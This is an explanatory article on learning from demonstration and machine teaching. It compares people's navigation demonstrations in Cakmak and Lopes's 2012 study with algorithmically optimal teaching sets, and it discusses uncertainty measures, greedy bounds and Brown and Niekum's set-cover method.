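# How People's Demonstrations Compare with Optimal Teaching Sets

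## What a teaching set is and how its informativeness is measured

In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task and an algorithm works out from the performance how a robot or software agent should act, so nobody has to write a program for the task. A demonstration is one such performance, made up of a starting point and the actions that follow from it. Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. A learner gains little more from ten runs down the same empty corridor than from one, but it may learn most of what it needs from a single run that starts in an awkward place.

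Machine teaching is the branch of computer science that studies how to choose such examples well. It assumes a teacher who knows both the target and the learner's algorithm, and who must find the training data that lead the learner to the target with the least effort. A teaching set is the collection of examples the teacher gives, and the optimal teaching set is the smallest one that conveys the task to the given learner. Early work dealt with classification, or sorting items into categories. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended it to tasks that take many steps, such as finding a way across a map. They computed highly informative demonstrations for some small maps and then had people teach the same tasks. Most people's demonstrations were less informative than the computed ones, and other groups have since tested whether the same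 is true of people who teach robot arms.

Judging how far people's demonstrations fall short of an optimal teaching set requires a measure of how informative a set of demonstrations is. Cakmak and Lopes used a geometric measure, which depends on particular assumptions about what a task is and how the learner learns.

### Why a few chosen examples can be enough

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate the gain from good choice with a learner that has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every item below the cut-off is negative and every item above it positive. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If it may pick its own questions, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, a negative one just below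 it and a positive one just above, and two are enough at any precision. (Theorists call this smallest number the teaching dimension.)

The general problem has the same form whatever the learner. For a teaching set D, the teacher solves

minimize cost(D), subject to risk(ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = learner(D).

Here cost is usually the number of examples, ŵ is the model the learner arrives at, and risk measures how far that model is from the target. One can also fix a budget of examples and minimize the risk. Either way, the optimal teaching set depends on the learner's algorithm. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one point on the line is enough to teach the slope of a line through the origin to a program that fits by ordinary least squares. Ridge regression, which pulls its estimates toward zero, gets the wrong slope from the same point, so the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate.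 A person who teaches a program the way they would teach a colleague may therefore be doing something sensible and still score badly.

### Tasks, rewards and features

A sequential task consists of states (for a navigating agent, the squares of the map), the actions available in each state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The optimal policy collects the most reward over the long run, usually with later rewards discounted, meaning they count for somewhat less than early ones.

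Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their learner on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s).

Each f describes a feature of the state, and its weight w determines how much that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, closeness to the curb, distance from pedestrians and a mild preference for the middle lane. They remark that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently write down the weights. People teach by demonstration because they can often act on a trade-off that they cannot put into numbers.

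Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally from then on. Its expected feature counts, μ(s, a), are a list of k numbers, each the total amount of one feature it can expect to encounter, discounted if the task uses discounting. Because reward is a weighted sum of the features, the total reward the agent can expect is w · μ(s, a), the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

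### One inequality for each choice

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the usual problem backward. Instead of starting from a reward and finding the best behavior, the learner starts from behavior and infers the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and the studies of teaching use the same reasoning for single choices. If a competent teacher takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good as anything else available there:

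w · μ(s, a) ≥ w · μ(s, b), for every other action b.

The learner knows the counts but not the weights w, so each inequality is a condition on w. Every possible weight vector is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the points that satisfy an inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A demonstration yields one inequality for each action not taken at each state it passes through, though many of these are redundant. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form a wedge with its tip at the origin, and the true weights lie somewhere in it.

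Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a robot's choices can set both lower and upper bounds on a weight. Their delivery robot dislikes both mud and extra steps. When it makes a two-step detour around mud, an observer can conclude that it dislikes mud at least as much as two extra steps. When it goes through mud because the detour would take four steps, the observer can conclude that it dislikes mud no more than four extra steps. Lee and colleagues also point out that the inequality compares the robot's path only with paths that deviate by one action and then return to the optimal policy. A human observer would more likely imagine a robot that consistently avoids mud. The one-action comparison is right for a computer learner because that is how the learner works, but it is another reason that an informative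 demonstration for a program can differ from one for a person.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also turn comparisons between two runs, corrections of a run and emergency stops into half-spaces. In their simulations on a small grid, five demonstrations left a smaller region of possible weights than five pieces of any other type of feedback, because each demonstration contributes many inequalities, while each comparison, correction or stop contributes only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between arbitrary runs narrow the weights the most. Teachers in the user studies give only a handful of examples, which favors demonstrations.

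### Remaining uncertainty

The size of the surviving wedge gives the measure. Cakmak and Lopes assume that every weight lies between fixed limits, so that the candidates fill a cube (a square if there are two features). They draw a large number N of weight vectors uniformly from the cube and count those that satisfy every inequality:

remaining uncertainty = (number of sampled weight vectors that satisfy all inequalities) / N.

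A lower share means a more informative set. Cakmak and Lopes put a minus sign in front of the share in their formula so that their selection algorithm can maximize the resulting value, but they report the share as a positive number.

In a small invented example, an agent crosses a map to a goal. Each light square it crosses adds a to its reward, and each dark square adds b. Both weights lie between −1 and 1, and there is no discounting. The teacher knows the true values, a = −0.2 and b = −0.8, so the penalty for a dark square is four times that for a light one. From every start, the agent has two routes, one entirely light and one entirely dark, and its first step commits it to one of them.

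| Start | Light route | Dark route | Agent takes | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 squares (−1.2) | 2 squares (−1.6) | light | b ≤ 3a |
| Q | 10 squares (−2.0) | 2 squares (−1.6) | dark | b ≥ 5a |
| R | 2 squares (−0.4) | 12 squares (−9.6) | light | b ≤ a/6 |

A learner that sees P and Q can conclude that b lies above 5a and below 3a. This is possible only if a is negative, so light squares must carry a penalty, and dark squares must carry one three to five times as large. On a plot with a and b as axes, all the candidates together fill a square of area 4. Those consistent with P and Q form a thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1/3, −1) and (−1/5, −1), whose area is 1/15, or 1.7% of the square.

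If R replaces P, the agent still acts optimally and the learner still gets two demonstrations, but b can lie anywhere between 5a and a/6. This leaves 20.4% of the square, about twelve times as much as with P.

The agent's choice at R, two light squares over twelve dark ones, reveals little about how much worse it finds dark ground than light, although it looks more emphatic than the choices at P and Q. An agent that disliked light ground five times as much as dark would have made the same choice. The preferred route changes when the ratio of the dislike of dark ground to the dislike of light equals the number of light squares divided by the number of dark ones: 3 at P, 5 at Q and 1/6 at R. The true ratio is 4, so P and Q bound it closely from both sides, while R's bound is far below it. The two routes differ in reward by 0.4 at P and at Q, and by 9.2 at R. Starts even closer to the switch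 narrow the range further. With 7 light squares against 2 dark at one start and 9 against 2 at the other, 0.8% of the square of possible reward weights remains.

The demonstrations also have to come from both sides of the switch. P and R together leave 31.3% of the candidates, because the agent takes the light route both times and neither demonstration limits how bad dark ground may be. A single start of this kind always leaves exactly half the square, since any straight line through the center cuts a square into equal halves. P alone and R alone therefore score the same on the measure. This is partly because weights are allowed to be positive. If the learner knew from the outset that both kinds of ground had negative weights, P alone would leave 16.7% of the candidates and R alone 91.7%.

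### Decision points

Decision points are states, such as P and Q, where two or more options are nearly equally good. Cakmak and Lopes got the idea from what their algorithm selected, and concluded that a good teacher shows the range of decision points that matter for the task. The opening sketch in their paper follows the same logic. A teacher wants to convey a preference for shaded ground and can start a demonstration at A, B or C. A run from A along the shaded road shows the preference best, a run from B shows nothing, and a run from C shows only a preference between road lengths.

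The map does not mark decision points. Their locations depend on the weights, so a teacher has to find the places where their own preference is close to switching. People may well prefer to demonstrate clear cases, which feel more like examples of the rule.

Teaching at the tipping point is vulnerable to mistakes, though, because the inequality assumes a teacher who never errs. Many learners use a softer assumption, in which a teacher picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β · w · μ(s, a)). Here β measures how reliable the teacher is, and the assumption approaches the strict inequality as β grows without limit. With β = 5 in the light-and-dark example, the agent would choose the wrong route about 12% of the time at P and almost never at R. The most informative starts are therefore also the ones where a fallible teacher is most likely to go wrong, and a wrong choice there makes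 a learner that uses the strict inequality discard the true weights. Remaining uncertainty may still look low afterward, because it measures how many candidates are left and not whether the right one is among them.

### What the number leaves out

A teaching set seldom has to reduce the remaining uncertainty to zero. Doubling both weights in the example changes none of the agent's choices, so demonstrations can reveal the ratio between the weights but not their scale. The map also limits how far uncertainty can fall. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a grid of six cells, one gray and five white, with discounting. The optimal policy as a whole implies that white cells do not have positive reward and that a gray cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. These two constraints rule out all but 4.9% of the square of possible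 weights, and no set of demonstrations on that grid can rule out more. A single demonstration from the top right cell is enough to reach 4.9%. A different demonstration of the same policy shows only that gray is no better than white, which leaves 12.5%.

So a human teacher should be judged against the best value attainable on the map used. Brown and Niekum accordingly define the target as the set of weights that would remain possible after the learner saw the complete optimal policy. Any weights in that set, however large it is, make the learner behave correctly everywhere on that map, but they may fail on other maps. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that a different environment would have exposed.

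Lee and colleagues account for the missing scale by fixing the length of the weight vector at one and measuring the wedge as the share of the resulting sphere's surface that survives. In the light-and-dark example the sphere is a circle. P and Q leave 2.0% of it and Q and R leave 19.2%, so the ranking stays the same but the factor between them drops from about twelve to about ten. These ratios depend somewhat on the choice of measure, which is a reason not to compare percentages across studies too closely.

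Brown and Niekum found two more serious weaknesses in this measure. First, if a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the inequalities become an equation. With two features, the equation determines the ratio. With three, a whole plane of candidates satisfies it, and because a plane has no volume, the computed uncertainty is zero even though many candidates remain. Second, with many features the remaining wedge can be so narrow that no sampled point falls into it, and the estimate is again zero. When Brown and Niekum used this measure to select demonstrations on 9-by-9 grids with eight features, a learner trained on them chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states, depending on the number of samples. A method that covers the necessary inequalities directly, without using volumes, brought this below 1%. The maps that Cakmak and Lopes gave to people have only three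 features, and sampling works much better with so few.

### What a human teacher may choose

An algorithm and a person can be compared only on the choices the experimenter leaves to the person. There are four such choices, and a teacher may be good at one and poor at another.

Participants in Cakmak and Lopes's study chose only the start state of each demonstration. They clicked on a square, and the program drew the optimal path from there. Every demonstration was therefore optimal, so the true weights satisfied every inequality, and any shortfall in informativeness came from where people chose to start.

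A teacher who controls the path also chooses the actions along it, and so can make mistakes or deliberately exaggerate for the learner's benefit. Brown and Niekum cite 2016 experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people moved differently when teaching a task than when just doing it.

If the experimenter fixes the state and the teacher supplies only the action, the teacher does not select informative situations. The question is then how close the teacher's action comes to the best one.

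Finally, a teacher may give a **reward**. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), participants saw a robot arm's position and a possible movement from there, both set in advance, and used a slider to rate how much reward the movement deserved. Participants did not demonstrate any behavior themselves. The learner needs eight such ratings, and in an optimal teaching set all eight are correct.

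## Cakmak and Lopes's four navigation tasks and the demonstrations their algorithm chose

The participants in the 2012 study chose only where each run began, and the algorithm that set the standard for them does little more than that. Cakmak and Lopes supply it with the true feature weights and a list of possible start states, and it builds a teaching set one demonstration at a time:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights.
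2. For every possible start, calculate how much uncertainty would remain if a run from there joined the set.
3. Take the start that would leave the least.
4. Generate several optimal runs from that start and keep the one that leaves the least uncertainty, provided it improves on the set so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold.

The method is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next demonstration at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Checking every combination would find the best set, but the number of combinations quickly grows too large to check.

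If every state has a single best action, each start has only one optimal run, so step 4 has only one run to pick. When actions tie for best, step 2 averages over the possible runs, so it can pass over a start that has one excellent run among several poor ones. Cakmak and Lopes acknowledge that the algorithm may then miss the best demonstration, but argue that the loss is small if the error is small.

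### Two maps, four reward settings

Both maps are small grids with obstacles, and every open square has exactly one of three features. The first map has a star in one corner, which ends the run, and light and dark gray ground everywhere else. The second has a star in one corner, a diamond in another, and only light ground between them. Cakmak (2012) lists the weights in her doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*.

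| Task | Weights | Optimal behavior | Demonstrations chosen | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | star 2, light −1, dark −1 | shortest path to the star | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | star 2, light −1, dark −10 | long light routes to avoid dark ground | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | star 1, diamond 1, ground −1 | nearer goal | 2 | 0.035 |
| 4 | star 1, diamond 2, ground −1 | nearer goal, with a slight pull to the diamond | 2 | 0.027 |

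In Task 1 every square carries the same penalty, so only the length of the route matters. The algorithm starts its demonstration at the farthest square from which the two routes to the star are equally long. In Task 2 a dark square carries ten times the penalty of a light one. The algorithm starts on the lower dark square, from which the agent takes the light route even though the dark one is shorter. The Task 1 start would be a poor choice here because a learner could explain the demonstration by equal penalties.

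A share as small as 0.0006 is hard to estimate by sampling: with 10,000 samples it would rest on about six points.

On the second map, one demonstration is not enough, because a run to the star might mean either that the agent likes the star or that it wants to avoid the diamond. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm therefore chose two demonstrations for each task, starting near the point where the two goals are equally good choices. In Task 3 this is the midpoint. In Task 4, Cakmak and Lopes write that the point shifts toward the goal with the higher reward, which looks like a mistake. The diamond is worth 1 more than the star and each step subtracts 1, so without discounting an agent will walk one extra step for the diamond, which puts the point slightly nearer the star.

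That single step is also the only difference between the two tasks. The best run from a square differs between them only if the square's distances to the two goals differ by at most one. The best run from any other square is the same in both tasks, so if a teacher starts close to either goal, the learner can't tell that the diamond is worth twice as much.

### Gains over random starts

Cakmak and Lopes compared these sets with optimal runs from randomly chosen starts. They tracked the remaining uncertainty, trained a learner on each set, and counted how often its actions agreed with the true policy. Random starts took on average 16 times as many demonstrations to reach similar performance in Tasks 1 and 2, and 8 times as many in Tasks 3 and 4. The algorithm used one demonstration on the first map and two on the second, so random starts needed about 16 on either map. Tasks 2 and 4, where the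 weights are less balanced, were harder to learn.

Random choice is a weak baseline because it can repeat a start or use several runs on neighboring squares. A person looking at the map would probably avoid both, so these factors give little evidence of how far people fall short.

### What the greedy method guarantees

Choosing demonstrations greedily can miss the best set, because the best single demonstration need not belong to the best pair. Cakmak and Lopes use a classic result on greedy selection to limit how far this method can fall short of the best set. The result applies to the share of candidate weights that a set of demonstrations removes, 1 + G, where G is minus the remaining uncertainty. Adding a demonstration never lowers this share, because weights that have been ruled out stay ruled out. The share is also submodular, meaning that a demonstration removes no more when added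 later than when added earlier, since earlier demonstrations may already have removed some of the weights it excludes.

Suppose the best set of m demonstrations removes a share F*, and the greedy set has removed F so far. Adding the whole best set would bring the total to at least F*, so some member of it must add (F* − F)/m or more. The greedy method picks a demonstration that adds at least as much, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of F* is missing. This bound is zero for one demonstration and a quarter for two, and it rises toward 1/e, about 37%, as m grows. The greedy set therefore removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size removes.

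The paper states the bound for G itself, as G(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · G(best), which cannot hold because G is negative. If the best set left 10% of the weights, G(best) would be −0.10, and the greedy set would have to leave 6.3% or less, making it better than the best set. In a later thesis, Cakmak adds that the theorem holds for a given number of demonstrations, but keeps the same inequality.

The corrected bound is weak when teaching works well. If the best set left 0.06% of the weights, a large greedy set could leave 37%, about 600 times as much, and still satisfy the bound. The bound is tighter for two demonstrations, but if the best pair left 3.5%, the greedy pair could still leave 27.6%. So the theorem does not show that the pairs chosen for Tasks 3 and 4 are close to the best. Checking every pair would be easy on maps this small, since 50 possible starts make only 1,225 pairs.

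### Volume of weights and loss in behavior

Even a perfect search would only minimize the volume of surviving weights, and what matters to someone training an agent is how it behaves. Brown and Niekum measure this by the policy loss:

Loss = w* · (μ(teacher's policy) − μ(learner's policy)),

where w* stands for the true weights and μ for the expected feature counts. This is the reward that the learner forgoes, by the teacher's standards, when it follows the policy it has inferred.

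A large difference in volume can make little or no difference to the loss, as in the invented light-and-dark map with starts P, Q and R. Demonstrations from P and Q leave 1.7% of the candidate weights, and every one of them sends the agent the right way from all three starts. The loss is therefore zero, and a smaller volume would not reduce it. P and R leave 31.3%, and Q and R leave 20.4%. A learner that picked a surviving candidate at random would go wrong at the start it had not seen 95% of the time after P and R and 92% of the time after Q and R, losing 0.4 in either case. The volume after P and R is about one and a half times the volume after Q and R, but the expected losses are almost the same.

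The stopping rule has the same problem. The threshold in step 5 isn't tied to the policy loss, so, as Brown and Niekum point out, someone would have to tune it for every map. If it is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, the algorithm stops before the learner has enough demonstrations. In their own tests, they ran the algorithm until no further demonstration lowered the estimate.

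Ties make the problem worse because they can reduce the measured volume to zero. In the full version of their paper, Brown and Niekum run the algorithm on a small map with red and gray squares. The algorithm measures no remaining uncertainty, even though its demonstrations give no evidence about whether red or gray is worse and none starts from the upper right corner.

Task 1 has such a tie at the starting point the algorithm chose. If the two routes to the star cross different ground, one demonstration from there shows only that the ground on its route is no worse than the ground on the other. A second demonstration by the other route would show the reverse, and together they would establish that light and dark ground are equally good to cross, which is what the task is meant to teach. The measure would drop from 0.16 to zero, although the value of the star would still be uncertain. So 0.16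 is the standard for a single demonstration, not the least uncertainty the map allows.

### Covering inequalities instead of shrinking a volume

Brown and Niekum replace the volume with a list. They begin with all the weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal, called its behavioral equivalence class. Any of these will do, except for the useless case in which every state has the same reward. The class is bounded by a finite number of inequalities, and a teaching set that produces all of them has done its job. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, works as follows:

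1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy and its expected feature counts.
2. Write down every inequality that the whole policy implies.
3. Remove the redundant ones, using a linear program to check whether the others already enforce each inequality.
4. Generate runs from every start and note which of the remaining inequalities each run produces.
5. Add the run that covers the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until none is left.

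This needs no samples or threshold. An inequality that removes only a small part of the volume still counts in full, as it should, because a learner whose weights fall in that part will act wrongly somewhere.

*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies the same problem for a learner that copies actions directly instead of inferring a reward. Each demonstrated state eliminates a set of possible weights, and the teacher looks for the fewest states that together eliminate all the weights that demonstrating the full policy would. These sets are infinite, so the method converts the problem into a finite one before solving it.

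Brown and Niekum's test on 9-by-9 grids used 20 random maps, and each demonstration was a single state and action. The full results add running times and a random baseline:

| Method | Demonstrations | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
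| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stops after four to eight demonstrations, when about seventeen are needed, so it does worse than random choice with more demonstrations. The fairest test of good selection is to compare set cover with random choice, because their sets are nearly the same size. Set cover reduces wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.7%. With 10 million samples instead of 1 million, the volume method takes more than six times as long and lowers wrong actions by only one percentage point, although it halves the loss, evidently because the remaining mistakes are less serious.

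Ties are not the only reason the volume method chose too few demonstrations. In a further test on 6-by-6 grids, Brown and Niekum gave the teacher a policy with one fixed action per state and used longer runs, but the method still chose too few when there were ten or more features.

Set cover is also greedy, and its stated guarantee needs correcting. Brown and Niekum claim a factor of 1 − 1/e for the smallest number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to the number of inequalities covered by a fixed number of runs. To cover every inequality, the standard bound allows greedy choice to use up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of runs, where d is the most inequalities that one run covers. With four actions per state, as in Brown and Niekum's worked example, a single state and action yields at most three inequalities, so the factor is at most 1.83. The smallest covering sets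 in the experiment could therefore average as few as 9.4 demonstrations instead of 17.2.

Researchers still use behavioral equivalence classes to measure how informative a demonstration is. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) applies them to demonstrations that robots give to people.

### The word "optimal" in a comparison with people

The optimal values that Cakmak and Lopes compare with their participants' scores are the ones their greedy algorithm reached on the volume measure. For Tasks 1 and 2 this makes little difference, since the greedy choice of one demonstration is also the best choice, apart from the averaging over ties. For Tasks 3 and 4 a better pair may exist, but because uncertainty cannot fall below zero, it could improve on the algorithm by at most 0.035 in Task 3 and 0.027 in Task 4. Every group of participants averaged 0.11 or more, so the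 approximation hardly changes the difference between people and the algorithm. The ratio of people's scores to the algorithm's is much less reliable. In Task 2, where the algorithm's value is 0.0006, a handful of sampled points could double or halve that ratio.

Brown and Niekum's objection about behavior also applies to the comparison with people, because Cakmak and Lopes scored the participants by the volume of uncertainty that remained. That score alone can't show whether someone who left twice as much uncertainty as the algorithm taught the learner the same policy or a worse one. Cakmak and Lopes did count the learner's correct actions in the simulations with random starts, but not for the human teachers.

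A set is also optimal only for the learner the algorithm assumes. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested 54 people as learners instead of teachers, asking them to infer an agent's preferences from two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games. People who saw the sets chosen by set cover then predicted the agent's best path in 61% of new situations, compared with 65% for demonstrations of medium informativeness and 67% for the least informative ones. The differences were not statistically significant, but the order is the reverse of what the informativeness measure predicts. Participants also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative, possibly because two or three subtle examples with no repetition are too few for a person to learn from.

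## What 80 people demonstrated on the same four tasks, with and without advice

Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people aged 22 to 56 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person taught one of the four navigation tasks. Half the people on each task got advice on how to choose demonstrations, which made eight groups of ten. The job paid $0.25 and offered a $4 prize to the teacher who trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

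### What participants could choose

Participants read that they had to teach a robot to cross the terrain of another planet. The robot had to reach the star on the first map and either the star or the diamond on the second. Participants also read one sentence about the trade-off in their task. In Task 1, dark and light ground used the same amount of battery energy, and in Task 2, dark ground used ten times more. In Task 3, the star and the diamond held equal treasure, and in Task 4, the diamond held twice as much.

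The map appeared below these instructions. When a participant clicked a square, a program drew the optimal path from it, and a "demonstrate" button sent that path to the learner. In Tasks 1 and 2 participants could give only one demonstration, so they chose only the starting square. In Tasks 3 and 4 they could give several but were told to use as few as possible, so they also chose how many to give.

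Participants could look at as many paths as they liked before submitting one. They could find a decision point without knowing the weights by looking for two neighboring squares whose paths lead in different directions. Cakmak and Lopes don't report how many squares people tried, but a few clicks would have been enough. A poor choice of start therefore probably reflects a mistaken idea of what a good demonstration is, not ignorance of how the robot behaves.

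Clicking mattered most in Task 4, where the robot will walk only about one extra step for the diamond. The task description didn't give the penalty for each step, so someone who read that the diamond held twice the treasure might have guessed that the robot would walk twice as far for it and looked for the decision point in the wrong place.

### The advice

The natural group's only instruction was a single line asking them to try to choose the most informative paths for the robot. The guided group instead read a short paragraph explaining that the most informative paths let the robot see every type of terrain and show which way to go when there are several reasonable options. A path is more informative if other paths that start nearby would also be good, and less informative if the alternatives are obviously bad. All four guided groups read the same text.

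This advice describes a decision point but doesn't explain how to find one. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) explains why advice often has to take this form. To follow a greedy teaching algorithm exactly, a person would have to simulate the learner and rank every possible example, which nobody can do by hand. The paper instead recommends a rule of thumb that describes the examples the algorithm tends to choose. The rule depends on the learner, not the task, so someone has to write it only once for each learner.

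The advice combines two ideas, variety of terrain and closeness of the choice, but only closeness reliably helps. The learner gains little from a route that crosses both kinds of ground but passes no decision point. A participant who remembered only the part about terrain could follow it and still choose a poor starting point.

At the end, guided participants answered a question about whether the advice was intuitive and understandable. Cakmak writes in her thesis that she deleted the data of anyone who reported not understanding it and recruited a replacement, but she doesn't say how many people this affected. The guided results therefore describe only people who said they understood the advice. She mentions no comparable filter for the natural group in this experiment.

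### How well each group taught

For each group of ten people, the table shows how many gave an optimal teaching set, meaning the one the algorithm chose, and the average remaining uncertainty, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Task | Optimal teachers, natural | Optimal teachers, guided | Uncertainty, natural | Uncertainty, guided | Uncertainty, algorithm | Natural against guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
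| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 (0.25) | 0.31 (0.04) | 0.16 | t = 0.41, p = 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 (0.16) | 0.30 (0.25) | 0.0006 | t = 2.59, p < 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 (0.14) | 0.11 (0.11) | 0.035 | t = 1.96, p = 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 (0.15) | 0.24 (0.17) | 0.027 | t = 1.97, p = 0.06 |

Without advice, 5 of 40 people taught optimally, all in Tasks 1 and 3, where the two kinds of ground or the two goals have equal weights. With advice, 17 of 40 taught optimally, still fewer than half, and the average uncertainty was lower in every task.

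Cakmak and Lopes argue that the five unadvised successes came from insight rather than luck, citing the participants' own explanations. One wrote, "I tried to involve as many crossroads as possible," which is close to the advice the other group received. Another explanation they quote is less convincing. This participant wanted a route with several different elements that the robot might meet. In the longer version in Cakmak's thesis, the participant also recommends "as many obstacles as possible" so that the robot would be ready. Cakmak lists routes past obstacles among the common mistakes, so this participant seems to have found a good start partly through an idea that misled others.

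The difference in the number of optimal teachers, 5 of 40 against 17 of 40, is unlikely to be chance. If the advice had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 0.3% of the time (pooled test, z ≈ 3.0, calculated for this report and not taken from the paper). Within any single task, the counts are too small for the difference to reach the usual 5% threshold.

The paper is inconsistent about which differences in uncertainty are significant. Cakmak and Lopes write that the effect is statistically significant only in Task 3 and that Tasks 2 and 4 show a positive trend. In their table, p is below 0.05 only for Task 2, and it is 0.07 for Task 3 and 0.06 for Task 4. The thesis has the same inconsistency. The text most likely swaps Tasks 2 and 3, since the t value for Task 2 matches the printed averages and standard deviations.

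The significance labels matter little. Recalculating the tests for Tasks 3 and 4 from the rounded figures gives p of about 0.05 for both, so rounding alone could move either across the significance threshold. Averaged over the four tasks, advice lowered the remaining uncertainty by 0.135, with a standard error of about 0.04 (own arithmetic). This average is better evidence of a real effect than any one of the four comparisons.

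### The share of the gap closed

To see how much of people's shortfall the advice removed, one can divide the improvement by the distance from natural teaching to the algorithm:

share of the gap closed = (natural − guided) / (natural − algorithm).

For Task 2, this share is (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.54 − 0.0006), or 44%. The next table compares these shares with the simpler ratio of people's uncertainty to the algorithm's. All of its figures are my own calculations from the published averages.

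| Task | Natural ÷ algorithm | Guided ÷ algorithm | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 900 | 500 | 44% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 62% |
| 4 | 14 | 8.9 | 41% |

Ratios to the algorithm's result exaggerate how much unadvised people's performance differed between tasks. Their demonstrations left 54% of the candidate weights in Task 2 and 34% in Task 1, yet the ratios make them 900 times worse than the algorithm in Task 2 and only twice as bad in Task 1. Most of this contrast arises because the algorithm's single demonstration excludes almost all the candidate weights in Task 2 but leaves 16% in Task 1.

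Sampling error in the algorithm's very small value could also halve or double the Task 2 ratios, but it barely affects the share of the gap closed.

The shares are also imprecise because each average is based on ten people. A rough 95% interval for Task 2 runs from 8% to 81%. The interval for Task 1 includes both a marked worsening and complete closure of the gap, so the 17% is almost no evidence of the effect of advice on that task.

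Cakmak and Lopes conclude that advice helps more when the task is harder. The drops in uncertainty fit this: they were 0.24 and 0.15 in the harder tasks, 2 and 4, and 0.03 and 0.12 in Tasks 1 and 3. The shares don't fit as well, since the largest is in Task 3. Cakmak suggests that easy tasks might gain less because a randomly chosen demonstration is not much worse than the best one, which would explain the small drop in Task 1.

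### A few people improved a great deal

An average can fall because everyone teaches slightly better or because a few people teach much better. The published figures make it possible to tell these apart, at least roughly. If each optimal teacher scored the same as the algorithm, subtracting them from the group total gives the average for everyone else. Among people who did not teach optimally, the average uncertainty without and with advice was:

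- 0.42 and 0.41 in Task 1
- 0.54 and 0.50 in Task 2
- 0.28 and 0.22 in Task 3
- 0.39 and 0.33 in Task 4

At least about three quarters of the improvement in each task came from the extra people who found the best demonstrations. Among people who missed them, those with advice did little better than those without. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit, because the advice probably turned the most capable people into optimal teachers and left a weaker group behind. Still, the advice doesn't seem to have nudged everyone toward better starts.

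Task 2 is the clearest case. One inequality always leaves half of the candidates, further inequalities can only remove more, and a demonstration that yields no inequalities leaves all of them. No demonstration can therefore score between 0.5 and 1, apart from sampling error. Four guided people left almost no candidates, so the other six must have averaged 0.50 for the group to average 0.30. The standard deviation is too small for anyone to have scored 1, so all six must have scored close to 0.5, and nobody scored near the group's average.

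The same reasoning applies to the natural groups. Their average of 0.54 in Task 2 is possible only if someone left all the weights open, perhaps by starting on the star itself. The standard deviation fits exactly one such person, with the other nine near 0.5. In Task 1, the natural group's large standard deviation also implies that one person's demonstration excluded nothing. Without that person, the group's average would be about 0.27, lower than the guided average of 0.31. One careless participant can therefore account for the whole apparent benefit of advice in Task 1, and the guided groups had a filter that could have removed such a person.

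This reconstruction depends on the printed standard deviations, and at least one of them looks wrong. If four of the ten guided people in Task 1 scored 0.16 and the group averaged 0.31, the standard deviation must be at least 0.12, but the printed figure is 0.04. It could be a misprint, or some runs that Cakmak and Lopes counted as optimal may have scored well above 0.16. That is possible where two routes tie, since the program may draw either one.

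### Why the common mistakes taught the learner little

Cakmak and Lopes list four common mistakes but don't say how many people made each one or how the mistakes were divided between the guided and natural groups.

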